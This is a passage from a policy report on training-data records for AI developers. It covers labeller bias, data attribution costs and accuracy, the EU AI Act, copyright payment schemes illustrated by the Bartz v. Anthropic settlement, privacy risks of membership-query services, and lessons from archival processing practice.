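When a model labels the data, the developer should record its name, version and instructions. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that models' labels were closer to those of some demographic groups than others, and that these groups varied by model. On one dataset, a small Llama model was more aligned with men aged 30 to 50 from the Indian cultural sphere, and a small Qwen model with men aged 18 to 30 from Arab cultures.

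### Can training make up for unrepresentative data?

Shen and colleagues argue that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient, because training can reweight it. If they are right, the board could spend 1,600 hours measuring a share that does not determine how the model behaves.

There is good evidence that even perfectly representative pretraining data is not enough to prevent bias. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* describes research in which post-trained models favoured female and Black job applicants and disadvantaged applicants with disabilities. These effects were much weaker before post-training.

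The evidence that representative data is unnecessary is more mixed. Vo and colleagues further trained a version of Olmo 3 on 60 questions, pairing each with many different valid answers. Preferences that persisted when questions were reworded fell from 10.8% of questions to 6.3%, and those that did not persist fell from 25.0% to 14.7%. Training therefore removed about two fifths of both kinds, including the part that probably came from pretraining, but more than half remained. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on two pretrained models. Additional preference data reduced the differences between them, but pretraining could still influence them substantially even with very large amounts of this data.

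Reweighting also requires enough text. If a dialect makes up 0.007% of a corpus, the developer would have to repeat each document in it about 140 times to raise its share to 1%, and the model would probably learn those particular documents better than the dialect itself. The developer would also have to find the documents first, which requires the same labelling as measuring the dialect's share.

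The objection is therefore right about how to judge a model. The board should insist on equal marks for equivalent essays, whatever the shares in the corpus. No particular share would guarantee this. *Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, points out that no studies yet quantitatively connect data imbalances to bias in language models across all stages of training. The records are still useful for choosing a remedy, and they should include the weights used in training.

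### Tracing an answer to training examples

The methods so far start from the data. Data attribution instead starts from a model's output, such as a low mark, and estimates which training examples contributed to it. The most common approach uses influence functions, which estimate how the output would change if one training example were given slightly more weight in training.

1. For each training example, calculate the gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the model's error on that example changes as each of its weights changes.

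2. Calculate the gradient for the output under investigation.

3. Compare the two, with a correction for how the error curves as several weights change together. In symbols, influence = gᵀH⁻¹t, where g is the output's gradient, t is the training example's, and H describes the curvature.

4. Rank the training examples by their scores.

The gradients have billions of entries, so researchers compress them. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) did this for a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 and its 2.2 million post-training examples. Preparing the index took about 72 hours on one H200 chip, and the compressed gradients took up 647 gigabytes. Scoring all the examples for 1,000 outputs then took less than eight minutes. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million examples, preparation took up to 200 hours on two chips.

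The fictional developer could therefore index its 2 million post-training examples for a few hundred dollars, if its model is small and an H200 rents for $3 to $5 an hour. Its pretraining corpus has about 4,500 times as many documents as the Olmo dataset has examples. At the same rate, indexing the corpus would take about 330,000 chip-hours and cost $1 million to $1.6 million. The index would fill about 3 petabytes, more than 100 times the size of the corpus. Li and colleagues have not tested their method on a full pretraining corpus.

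Attribution is likely to become less expensive. *Influcoder* (2026) describes a small model trained to imitate influence rankings, which processes examples 18 times faster than the fastest comparable method. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents free software for attribution with very large models and pretraining datasets.

Accuracy is a bigger problem for investigating bias. In a small experiment, Li and colleagues removed single examples and retrained the model. The real effects had an average correlation of only 0.40 with the predicted ones. Attribution seems to work better when a few examples cause the behaviour. In one test, *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in the training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada, then removed the ten examples that attribution ranked highest for each error. The retrained model repeated the errors less often than when simpler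 methods chose the examples to remove.

Bias may rarely have such a concentrated cause. Vo and colleagues searched Olmo 3's post-training data for examples that could explain 1,590 of the model's preferences. They found some, including one in which a user asked for a random number and the reply was 42, the model's usual answer. For most preferences they found no single example that could explain them, and they suspect the causes are spread across many examples.

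The school board would therefore learn more from totals than from a list of top-ranked documents. The developer could score its post-training examples for several hundred pairs of essays, then add up the scores by source or by group of labellers. If one group accounts for much of the gap, the developer can retrain without that group's judgements and see whether the gap closes. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) also describes explanation as the distinctive use of attribution. Some people want to use the same scores to calculate royalties, which is harder to justify because the scores are so imprecise.

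Attribution requires the model's weights and the full text of every example it scores. Usually only the developer has both, but the board can supply the essays and receive the totals without seeing the data.

### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act counts systems that assess students' work as high-risk. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. According to Shen and colleagues, other articles require providers to give the organisations that use their systems information about the datasets, and to document how they collected and processed the data.

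The qualifications in Article 10 make the duty feasible but hard to enforce. An auditor cannot judge whether a share of 0.1% is "sufficiently" representative without knowing how much text a model needs to mark a dialect fairly, and nobody has established that. The requirement is easier to apply to test data. If 2% of the board's students write in Nigerian English, a set of 500 essays that mirrors the student population would contain only ten of theirs, too few to detect a modest gap. Under a sensible reading of the article, the provider would include several hundred.

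A company that adapts the fictional developer's model to mark essays can document its own examples, but it may know no more about the pretraining corpus than the board does.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A school board that buys a marking system before then should make the paired-essay test a condition of the contract, and require the supplier to obtain a random sample and the filter results from the developer if the system fails the test.

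## Paying rights holders and answering people who ask whether their data was used

Some rights holders want payment when a developer trains on their work, and some private individuals want to know whether a developer used their data. Both ask about particular documents. A book can be searched for by title, author and often ISBN, but a private individual may have only a name that thousands of other people share. The records a rights holder needs from the developer also depend on how the payment is calculated.

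### Three ways to divide the same money

Suppose the fictional developer has to divide $100 million among three rights holders whose text is in its training corpus. A fiction publisher owns 20,000 novels totaling 2 billion tokens. A newspaper owns 20,000 daily issues, which contain 5 million articles and 5 billion tokens. A medical publisher owns 10,000 textbooks totaling 3 billion tokens.

The simplest scheme pays a fixed sum per work, regardless of the work's length or its effect on the model. It requires a list of works, with an identifier and an owner for each, and proof that the developer had a copy. The payments depend heavily on what counts as a work. If each newspaper issue counts as one, there are 50,000 works and each earns $2,000. If each newspaper article counted separately, there would be 5.03 million works at $19.88 each, and the newspaper would receive $99.4 million.

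Under a collective licence, an organisation that represents many owners charges the developer one fee and distributes the money. A levy works similarly, but the law imposes it. Either can divide the money by category of text, which here would give fiction 20%, news 50% and medicine 30%. A random sample of the licensed text is enough to estimate these shares, so nobody has to identify individual novels. With a sample of 10,000 passages, the estimate for news would be within one percentage point, or $1 million, of the true share 19 times out of 20.

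The sample has to come from the part of the corpus that contains the rights holders' work. The three rights holders own 10 billion of the corpus's roughly 6.5 trillion tokens (26 terabytes at four bytes per token), so 10,000 passages sampled from the whole corpus would include only about 15 of theirs. The developer therefore needs to label each document with its source. The organisation can then use its membership records to divide each category's money among individual authors.

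A royalty by influence pays for each document's contribution to the model's answers. An attribution method estimates how much each training example affected an output. If many users ask medical questions, the method might attribute 65% of the influence to the textbooks, 25% to the newspaper and 10% to the novels. This scheme requires the full text, owner and training weight of every document, plus a sample of the model's outputs.

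| Scheme | What the records must contain | Novels | Newspaper | Textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum per work | Identifier and owner of each work, proof of a copy | $40 million | $40 million | $20 million |
| Collective licence or levy | Source labels, and the category of each passage in a sample | $20 million | $50 million | $30 million |
| Royalty by influence | Text, owner and training weight of each document, outputs, attribution scores | $10 million | $25 million | $65 million |

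The medical publisher would earn more than three times as much from the third scheme as from the first, so it has a strong reason to prefer the scheme with the most demanding records. But attribution isn't accurate enough yet to support that scheme (see the section on bias). Some attribution errors would cancel out across 5 million articles, but not for a novelist with two books.

If other websites have reposted the newspaper's articles, removing the newspaper's own copies from the training data would hardly change the model. Payments based on the effect of removing a document would then give the newspaper very little, even though its reporters wrote the articles. To correct for this, the developer would have to group all the copies of each article and decide which one is the original.

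### How lawyers built the works list in Bartz v. Anthropic

The best-documented case of a fixed sum per work is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by three authors against the developer of Claude. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 482,000 books before costs. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, the judge had ruled in June 2025 that training on legally acquired books was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without a licence. He had also ruled that downloading pirated copies was not fair use, and the class covered only the piracy.

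Anthropic is therefore paying for what it downloaded, whether or not it used the books for training. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) quotes the company's statement that no part of the two pirate collections was in the training corpus of any of its commercially released language models. This is Anthropic's account, not a finding by the court. If it is true, a complete list of those models' training data would have omitted the files that led to the settlement. The authors needed a record of what the company had acquired, where and when.

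Anthropic downloaded 5 million books from one collection, LibGen, and about 2 million from the other, PiLiMi, according to the Authors Guild. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website's *Search Tips for Works List Lookup* explains that Anthropic gave all of these files to the authors' lawyers during the lawsuit, and that the lawyers used them to build the list. The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Portal Goes Live* summarises the official account of how 7 million files became 482,460 works. About 3 million were duplicates, and 2.5 million were in languages other than English, most of them without a US copyright registration. Many of the remaining 1.5 million were also unregistered or were registered too late.

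A book had to meet three conditions to be on the list.

1. It had an ISBN, the standard number for books, or an ASIN, Amazon's product number. The lawyers could use these numbers to look up the book's copyright registration.

2. Someone had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. Courts presume that the facts in such a registration are correct, including the names of the author and owner.

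3. The registration also dated from before Anthropic's download or from within three months of publication. Without this, the owner could not have claimed statutory damages, which are sums that the law sets without proof of a loss.

The conditions on registration were mainly for legal reasons, but they also made the owners much easier to find. In their *Proposed Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the authors' lawyers argued that linking books to registrations by author or title alone would be "difficult, costly, and prone to error". According to the Authors Guild, such a search can fail because a registration may have a misspelled name, a pen name or a working title, and because the Copyright Office has not digitised some of the older registrations.

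Each entry on the finished list had a title, author, publisher, ISBN or ASIN, and registration number. The registration number identified the work, so two editions of a novel under the same registration could not earn two payments. One author objected that the list was unclear because the administrator had also given entries a "Unique ID" for filing claims. The court overruled the objection because the count of works was based on registration numbers.

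### From a list of books to a payment

Even with these identifiers, the settlement administrator had to search the web and combine records from the Copyright Office, writers' organisations, more than 170 publishers, an ISBN agency and Amazon to find people's addresses. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, it sent notices to 594,945 possible owners, and at least one notice did not bounce for 99.5% of the works.

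The administrator's estimated expenses were about $15 million, which is $31 per work, or 1% of a $3,000 award. The same cost per article would exceed the $19.88 that each article in the earlier example would earn. A fixed sum is therefore practical for registered books, but probably not for web pages, unless each owner claims for a whole site at once.

Owners had claimed only 54% of the works by 19 March 2026, less than two weeks before the deadline, but the final number was 449,731, or 93%. Owners withdrew some of the remaining 33,000, but most had no claim. This is an excellent result for a class action, but the unclaimed works suggest that a scheme covering books without registrations would leave many more payments unclaimed.

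Finding the owners did not settle how much each should get. For most books, the default was an equal split between author and publisher, but educational texts had no default because their contracts vary too much. When the administrator showed claimants each other's claims in September 2026, many authors found that their publishers had claimed shares that were "simply…wrong", according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). A court-appointed special master decides the disputes that claimants can't resolve. The evidence for who is owed what is in publishing contracts, so no training data record could have prevented these disputes.

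The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and by 19 August Anthropic had paid $1.05 billion plus interest. After fees and expenses, this was enough for a first payment of $2,203.56 per claimed work, according to Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), a court filing by the authors' lawyers. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website listed these payments as about 70% of each award, scheduled for the week of 23 November. Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* on 28 November that authors had started to receive the money.

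The last $450 million was due by September 2027 or within 30 days of certain funding events, whichever came first. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reports that the company's stock market listing has triggered the earlier date, so Anthropic should pay the rest in December 2026. Owners still in dispute have to wait for both payments.

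### Books that the list left out

The list covers about 7% of the downloaded files, or about a third of the English-language works that remained after the lawyers removed duplicates. Foreign owners could claim if they had registered in the United States, but Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* points out that they were less likely to have done so, because they don't need a registration for basic copyright protection. Several Italian publishers and others asked the court to expand the list. The court refused, reasoning that owners of unlisted books keep all their claims and can still sue.

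Those owners first have to find out whether Anthropic downloaded their books. Many search for their titles in a LibGen database published by *The Atlantic*, but it dates from March 2025. Anthropic downloaded its LibGen files in June 2021 and its PiLiMi files in July 2022, according to the Authors Guild, so a match may be a book that someone added to LibGen after Anthropic's download. The publisher Macmillan has the same problem on a larger scale, because it promised to compensate authors who missed out because it had failed to register their books. Writer Beware notes that Macmillan must work out which of these books were among the 7 million, and that apparently only the LibGen collection is public.

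A list of the downloaded files with their titles, identifiers and download dates would answer both questions without anyone handing over a book. The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy its pirated copies of class members' books. That is reasonable, but a developer that deletes files should keep a list of what it deleted, or people with later claims will have nothing to search.

### What legislators have proposed

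The itemised list that the European Parliament called for in 2026 would cover far more than books, because copyright protects almost anything a person writes from the moment of creation. For the fictional developer, the list would have nearly as many entries as the corpus has documents. It would help owners who don't know they have a claim, and website owners could search it by address. But web addresses do not identify who owns the text, so the list would not be enough to pay anyone a fixed sum. It would also omit files that a developer acquired but never trained on, like those in the Anthropic case.

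Members of the US Congress have proposed two other approaches. The CLEAR Act, a Senate bill from 2026, would require developers, before releasing a model, to tell the Copyright Office which copyrighted works are in its training data. The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in 2025, would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer used their work obtain a subpoena for records that identify the work. If the developer did not comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise.

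A subpoena reveals much less than an itemised list, because the developer answers only about one owner's works. It suits a novelist or a record label with an identifiable catalogue. A blogger is less likely to go to the trouble, and may have no basis for a good-faith belief that their work was used. The presumption is the most useful part of the TRAIN Act, because it makes the developer bear the consequences of missing records, which only the developer could have kept.

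The British government had not chosen a legislative approach. In a consultation that began in December 2024, it favoured letting developers train on any work they could lawfully access unless the owner had opted out, with new transparency duties in return. After strong opposition from writers and musicians, it announced in March 2026 that it no longer had a preferred option. British collecting societies were developing a licence for AI training, under which developers would pay authors and publishers through a collective organisation. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) argues that this would address some of the weaknesses of individual opt-outs. If the societies divide the fees by category, they could do so with much less detail about the training data than the European Parliament wants.

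Kochetkov coded 40 laws, court decisions and policy documents issued between 2019 and June 2026, mainly in the EU and the United States. None of them created a general duty to tell authors that a developer had trained on their work. He argues that the EU's public summary, which a later section examines, suits regulators better than the people who would have to act on it.

### Objections from developers

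Developers can reasonably object to the scale of an itemised list. The fictional developer's staff could not examine 10 billion documents, and $100 million divided equally among the documents would be one cent each. But a program can record each document's address and date during collection. Recognising works is much harder, though the developer does not have to do it alone. In the Anthropic case, the company supplied the files and the authors' lawyers identified the books. A law could divide the work the same way, requiring developers to list files and leaving owners to recognise their own works.

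Developers also often cannot tell who owns a text. A web page may contain an agency photograph, a quoted poem and comments by 50 readers, and the site's owner may have no right to license any of them. The lawyers in the Anthropic case had already excluded every unregistered book, so the success of the notices there does not show that developers can identify owners more generally. However, developers can record where they got a text without knowing who owns it. Under a collective licence, the organisation that distributes the money could hold back a share for owners who come forward later.

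Developers are probably reluctant mainly because of the risk of lawsuits. According to Shen and colleagues, obeying California's training data law can make a developer easier to sue, so breaking it may be rational. The maximum civil penalty is $2,500 per violation, which is less than the settlement value of a single book in the Anthropic case. Private parties who sue over a missing disclosure must also show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure itself, not just because the developer used their work.

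For rights holders, the possibility of well-founded lawsuits is an argument for disclosure. But a public list would also attract weak claims, which developers would have to pay lawyers to answer. It would be fairer to let rights holders ask about their own works in confidence and to make staying silent worse for developers than answering honestly. A $2,500 penalty is far too low to do this, but the presumption in the TRAIN Act might be enough.

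Some developers argue that they have no reason to list what they trained on, because they owe nothing for lawful training. Shen and colleagues partly agree, since transparency will not protect creators if training on their copyrighted work is fair use. European law also allows commercial developers to mine text that they can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved the right.

But people often need the records to find out whether a particular use was lawful. In the Anthropic case, that depended on how the company had obtained its copies. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, another American case, the court rejected a fair use defence because the use was commercial, did not transform the material and affected a market for training data. In Europe, it depends on whether the owner had opted out by the time of the crawl, and Kochetkov notes that owners cannot inspect a training corpus to check.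 The objection is therefore a good argument against a general duty to pay, but not against recording each document's source, collection date, terms of access and any opt-out in force on that date.

### When people ask about their own data

A private individual usually doesn't want payment. A dentist, for example, may want to know whether a model was trained on his old forum post about his divorce, and to have the developer leave the post out of the next corpus. He needs the developer to answer a membership query, which none of the laws that Shen and colleagues surveyed requires. Those laws require at most a general statement that the data includes personal information, which is true of almost any large web crawl.

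European law goes some way towards giving people a right to know whether their data was used. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to ask an organisation whether it is processing data about them. Under Article 11, the organisation can decline if it shows that it cannot identify the person in its data, unless the person supplies information that makes this possible. The dentist would therefore be wise to send the forum post's web address along with his name. California's privacy law also gives people a right to see their data, but it excludes much publicly available information, and a developer could argue that this exclusion covers most of what it took from the web.

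Testing the model is not a reliable substitute, because the post, like a test question, may be in the corpus even if the model never repeats it.

Searching the corpus for the dentist's name would work badly too. If 40,000 documents contain the name David Miller and 12 of them are about him, a search for the name alone returns those 12 along with 39,988 about other people. Adding his town and profession might narrow the results to ten documents, seven about him and three about another dentist with the same name. That search would miss the other five documents about him, which do not mention both his town and his profession. Neither search would find documents that call him Dave or Dr Miller, or that give only his email address. Names in other alphabets make this worse, since websites may spell the same name in several ways.

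Filtering can also hide a document from a search. Some developers replace email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before training. A search for the dentist's email address would then find nothing, even if the rest of the post were still in the corpus. A developer that answers "no" should therefore state what it searched for and whether it searched the text from before or after the replacement.

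PayAuthors' *Did AI companies copy your work?* (2026) shows that name searches are unreliable even for published authors. PayAuthors, a commercial service, compares names with pirate library catalogues and US copyright registrations. It tells customers to expect a few misses and a few books by other people, and warns that a match does not prove that any company used the work. Authors can at least recognise their own titles in the results, but the dentist would have to read thousands of posts about strangers, which the developer should not show him.

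The search works much better if the person supplies something distinctive, such as a web address, an email address or a sentence from the post. The developer could look these up in seconds with a full-text index like the one for finding test questions. It should not build a permanent index of people from its corpus, even though this would make the answers more accurate. Gathering everything the corpus contains about each person in one place would threaten privacy much more than the scattered documents do.

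### How a query service can leak data

Asking whether personal data was used can reveal as much as the answer. To find out whether a developer has a post about his divorce, the dentist has to tell the developer about the divorce, and perhaps prove his identity with a passport. PayAuthors says it logs what people type, along with the time, their country and a code derived from their connection. Authors may not mind this when they search for their own names, but a log of private individuals' queries would record things they want to hide. A developer should use the queries only to carry out the search and delete them soon afterwards.

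The answers can also expose other people. Suppose the corpus contains a leaked list of patients from an addiction clinic. If anyone can use the service, an employer could enter a job applicant's name with the name of the clinic, and a "yes" would reveal that the applicant had been treated there.

Someone can even extract information they did not know if the service matches parts of a text. Suppose the corpus contains a woman's name followed by her ten-digit phone number. A stranger can search for her name followed by 0, then by 1, and so on until the service reports a match, then find each remaining digit the same way. This takes at most 100 queries. If the service matched only complete numbers, the stranger might need as many as 10 billion.

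Competitors could also use the service to work out which sources the developer had used, by submitting a few pages from each of thousands of websites. Shen and colleagues list the exposure of proprietary methods as one of the drawbacks of membership queries for developers.

Most of these leaks can be prevented, but the remedies make the service less useful. The developer could require proof of identity and answer only questions about the person who asks. It could also limit the number of queries and refuse to match fragments. A minimum length of 50 words, for example, would stop the stranger from guessing a phone number digit by digit, but it would also stop the woman from checking whether her number is in the corpus. For short details like these, the service could accept only complete phone numbers or email addresses, and first send a code to confirm that the number or address belongs to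 the person asking.

Queries about published works carry much less risk. A novelist who submits a chapter already has the text, and a "yes" reveals nothing private about anyone. The developer could therefore let authors search for long passages with few checks. It could handle requests about personal data separately, with staff who can judge whether a document is about the person who asked.

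## What archives know about the cost of describing things in detail

Archivists often look after more paper than anyone has time to read, so they have to decide how much detail to record about it. They have argued for decades about how much work that detail takes, and some have published rates in hours per foot of shelf. A developer deciding whether to document training data as 20 sources or as 10 billion documents faces a similar choice, although computers can make some detailed records of text with far less work than any detailed record of paper takes.

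### Collections, series, folders and items

An archive keeps the papers and other records that people and organisations leave behind. Archivists group these records by provenance, meaning who created or collected them, whereas libraries usually group books by subject. If a forestry professor and a timber company both wrote about the same redwoods, their papers form two collections. Where possible, archivists also keep papers in their creator's order, because it is evidence of how the creator worked.

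Harling (2014), in *MPLP as Intentional, not Necessarily Minimal, Processing*, describes organising the papers of Rudolf Becking, a forestry professor and environmental activist in northern California. The collection is everything he donated, and it fills 122 cubic feet. A series is a group of related material within the collection, such as the series on the history of logging in Humboldt County. Each series contains files, which are usually one or more folders, and each file contains items, such as a single letter or photograph. The collection, series, file and item correspond roughly to the whole corpus, the source, the web domain and the document in training data.

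Archivists describe a collection in a finding aid, a guide that covers who created the papers, their dates and extent, the contents of each series, and any restrictions, and often lists the boxes or folders. Researchers search finding aids online, order a box and look through it in a reading room. Because they only need the finding aid to find the right box, archivists rarely describe individual items.

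### The dispute over detailed work

In 2005 two American archivists, Mark Greene and Dennis Meissner, argued in *More Product, Less Process* that their profession was creating its own backlogs. Archivists were arranging individual papers and removing metal fasteners from some collections while others sat in storage, unknown to researchers. Greene and Meissner proposed a "golden minimum", the least work that makes a collection usable, with more detail only where a collection justifies it. For large twentieth-century collections, they suggested an average of four hours per linear foot of shelf space. They also wanted archives to let researchers use collections that nobody had organised yet.

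Greene and Meissner's main critic, Van Ness (2010), thought their evidence was weak. In *Much Ado about Paper Clips*, he noted that they had surveyed 99 archives, 64 of which belonged to colleges and universities and none to businesses. The questions about processing speed were numbers 93 and 94 of 104, and about a third of respondents skipped them. Greene and Meissner stressed the mean answer of 14.8 hours per cubic foot, but the median was 8 hours, and a few implausible answers, including one of 250 hours, had inflated the mean. Van Ness also argued that slow processing was only part of a larger problem, and that many archives had worked for years in the way Greene and Meissner recommended.

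His statistical point is right, but it does not justify detailed processing. A cubic foot of paper takes up very roughly a foot of shelf, so four hours would still be about half the median. The criticism in *A Defense of Preservation in the Age of MPLP* (2015) concerns the physical care of paper, so it matters less for a training corpus.

Harling objected to a common misreading of the proposal, that every collection should get the minimum. Her archive had no climate control, so she replaced metal paper clips throughout Becking's papers but removed only rusted staples. She gave each photograph in the logging series its own sleeve because the series included rare historical material. She used Greene and Meissner's ideas to decide where detail was worth the time, and a developer could use them the same way.

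The evidence on results is mixed. *Getting more for less* (2006) reports that the University of Montana reduced its processing time and backlog after adopting the approach. The ten campuses of the University of California adopted it in shared guidelines in 2012, but UC Libraries' *DPS Phase Two Report* (2020) reports that all of them still had backlogs of unprocessed and unknown digital content.

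In *Beyond Efficiency* (2024), McPhee, Dundon and colleagues evaluated the guidelines' effects across the university. They used a survey and focus groups, according to their slides for *Manuscripts and Archives at the University of California*. *More Than a Project* (Dundon, Bennett and Larkin, 2025) reports that they found many of the archives had fewer staff to process collections, and larger holdings, than ever before.

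This does not show that the guidelines failed, because nobody knows how large the backlogs would have been without them. A backlog also depends on how much material arrives and how many people work on it. A developer that adds datasets faster than its staff can describe them will fall behind even if the descriptions are short.

### How the University of California decides on a level

*Guidelines for Efficient Archival Processing in the University of California Libraries* (Dundon, McPhee and colleagues, 2020) is the current version of the guidelines. Archives elsewhere also use them, including the New York Public Library, which cites them in its manual *Efficient Processing*. Archivists can use the guidelines to score a collection, or one series within it, from 1 to 3 on each of four criteria.

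1. User interest: how much people use the material, or probably will. A score of 3 means high interest.

2. Subject relevance: how well it fits what the archive collects, and how much it adds to other sources on the subject. Again, 3 is high.

3. Access restrictions: whether agreements or laws prevent people from seeing it. This scale runs the other way, so 3 means almost no restrictions and 1 means severe ones.

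4. Barriers to use: whether its condition or format makes it hard to use. A score of 3 means serious problems that detailed work could reduce.

The total therefore lies between 4 and 12. A collection with 4 to 6 points gets a single description. One with 7 to 9 gets a description of each series, and archivists may consider adding a quick list of files. Only collections with 10 to 12 points qualify for detailed work on folders and, in some cases, items. Archivists can always choose a lower level than the score allows. Dundon, McPhee and colleagues advise them to err on the side of doing too little, because they can add detail later but cannot recover time spent on detail nobody needed.

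The guidelines also give average working times. The table applies the rates for material in average condition to 1,000 linear feet, assuming an archivist works 1,800 hours a year.

| Level | Hours per linear foot | Hours for 1,000 linear feet | Years for one archivist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 1–2 | 1,000–2,000 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Series | 3–6 | 3,000–6,000 | 1.7–3.3 |
| File (expedited) | 7–11 | 7,000–11,000 | 3.9–6.1 |
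| Folder (traditional) | 12–17 | 12,000–17,000 | 6.7–9.4 |
| Item | 18 or more | 18,000 or more | 10 or more |

These times include sorting and rehousing as well as writing descriptions. An archive can avoid most of this work by mixing levels of detail. If it worked at item level on its 10 most important feet of records, at 18 hours a foot, at folder level on another 90 and at collection level on the remaining 900, the whole job would take about 2,200 to 3,500 hours. That is at most a fifth of the time needed to work at item level throughout.

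The file and folder levels differ mainly in how many folders share an entry. In one of the guidelines' examples, a scholar left six folders of research on American utopian communities. At file level, the six folders share one entry with a title and a range of dates. At folder level, each folder has its own entry, so a researcher can see that one is about the Oneida Community and another about the Mormons.

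In another example, the folders contain farming records about apples, bananas and cabbages, but the sample series description, apparently by mistake, lists apples, oranges and cabbages. Someone searching the finding aid for bananas would miss this series. A one-line description of a training data source can mislead in the same way, and outsiders have no folder labels to check it against.

### Scoring the fictional developer's sources

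The fictional developer must adapt the method before using it. User interest becomes the number of people likely to ask about a source, including auditors and rights holders. Subject relevance becomes the source's probable influence on the model, which depends partly on its weight in training. Barriers to use become gaps that better records would fill, such as unrecorded languages or dates.

The access criterion has to be reversed for training data. An archive spends little on describing papers that nobody may read for 50 years, since a detailed finding aid would help few people. But outsiders can examine a public encyclopedia themselves, while they depend entirely on the developer's records for a confidential news archive. Restricted sources should therefore score 3 and open ones 1.

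The table gives scores for four sources and the post-training data. The scores are illustrative, and someone else could reasonably change several by a point.

| Part of the corpus | Interest | Influence | Access, as in archives | Gaps | Total, as in archives | Total with access reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old government reports | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Encyclopedia | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
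| Web crawl | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| Licensed news archive | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Post-training examples | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 11 |

Under the reversed criterion, the government reports and the encyclopedia need one entry each, and the encyclopedia's entry should include the date of the copy. The criterion justifies describing the web crawl by domain, the news archive by newspaper and year, and the post-training examples by batch. The original criterion would have allowed more detail for the encyclopedia and less for the news archive and the post-training examples, which outsiders cannot inspect.

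Describing all 20 sources at 40 hours each would take 800 hours, or a little over five months for one person. The developer could use those hours better by spending 10 on each of 13 simple sources, 50 on each of 5 others, and 210 on each of the 2 with the highest scores. Part of the time for the web crawl could be spent describing its 10,000 largest domains, which would take 167 hours at one minute each. If the crawl resembled FineWeb, those domains would account for 28% of its pages.

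Describing every document by hand is not feasible. At one minute each, describing 10 billion documents would take about 167 million hours, a year's work for roughly 93,000 people.

The scores are most useful for the records a developer keeps before anyone has asked a specific question, because archivists, too, work for readers they cannot foresee. For a specific question, such as the hospital's, the developer should still start from the decision that depends on the answer.

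### When searching is cheaper than describing

Describing paper records in more detail always costs more, because a person has to handle smaller and smaller units, but this doesn't always hold when a computer does the work. One large server could build an exact index of the fictional developer's 26 terabytes in about 28 days (672 hours), less than the 800 hours staff would need to describe the 20 sources. If the server rents for $6 an hour and staff cost $60 an hour, the index would cost about $4,000 to build and the descriptions $48,000. The developer would also have to pay to store the index, but could use it to find any phrase in any document.

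Archivists already use this difference. The California guidelines recommend leaving digital files in the order they arrive in and letting researchers search the file and folder names. Software lists the files and computes a hash for each one. It can also search for patterns that suggest private information, such as medical records, a task that would take a person weeks on paper.

But an index contains only the text, which usually leaves out details such as licence terms. People also have to know what to search for. The novelist can type a sentence from her book, but a linguist wondering which kinds of English the corpus contains has no obvious phrase to enter. A classifier could label every document by language or subject, although its labels can be badly wrong for rare groups, as happened with African American Language.

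The developer should therefore leave most work on individual documents to software, and spend its staff's time on what software cannot find in the text, such as contract terms, the reasons for choosing a source and known problems with it. Staff should also check samples of the automatic labels.

Archivists consider one description of a whole collection adequate in many cases, but developers would be wrong to cite this practice in defense of a very short public summary. Greene and Meissner wanted archives to describe less so that they could open more, and the California guidelines make even unprocessed collections open by default, with exceptions for legal restrictions, fragile materials and sensitive content. A researcher who finds a vague entry can order the box, but most people who read a vague summary of a training corpus cannot look at the data. A coarse description is much easier to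 justify if the developer also answers searches or lets an auditor inspect samples.

### Deciding what to collect, and recording what was left out

Archives also keep records of their own choices. *Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2020) argues that dataset builders should do the same. It contrasts archives, which start by deciding what to document, with machine learning datasets, which often start from whatever text is easy to get. Its case study is WebText, the training data for OpenAI's early model GPT-2, which consisted of 8 million documents linked from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. This method gave Reddit's users, who are not typical of the public, a large say in what the model learned from.

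Jo and Gebru interviewed archivists at the Hoover Archives at Stanford and describe how a collection gets in.

1. A mission statement sets out the subjects that the archive exists to document.

2. A collection policy turns this into rules on what to collect, what to leave out and where to look.

3. In appraisal, curators judge whether a particular set of papers fits the mission, how rare it is, whether its provenance is authentic, and what value it will have for future generations.

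4. During processing, archivists look at folders or documents and may discard some because they are irrelevant or would invade someone's privacy.

Committees are responsible for the first two steps and professional staff for the others. Archivists record their decisions throughout, including what they rejected. Jo and Gebru wrote that such layers of review were "unheard of" in machine learning, and acknowledged that adding them would increase cost and delay.

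The amount of work depends on whether people review individual documents or whole sources. For 10 billion documents, automatic filters have to do the fourth step, and the filter log records their decisions. But people can easily appraise 20 sources. If four reviewers spent five hours each on every source, the total would be 400 hours. For each source, they could record in a page or two why the developer wanted it, which alternatives the developer considered and who approved it.

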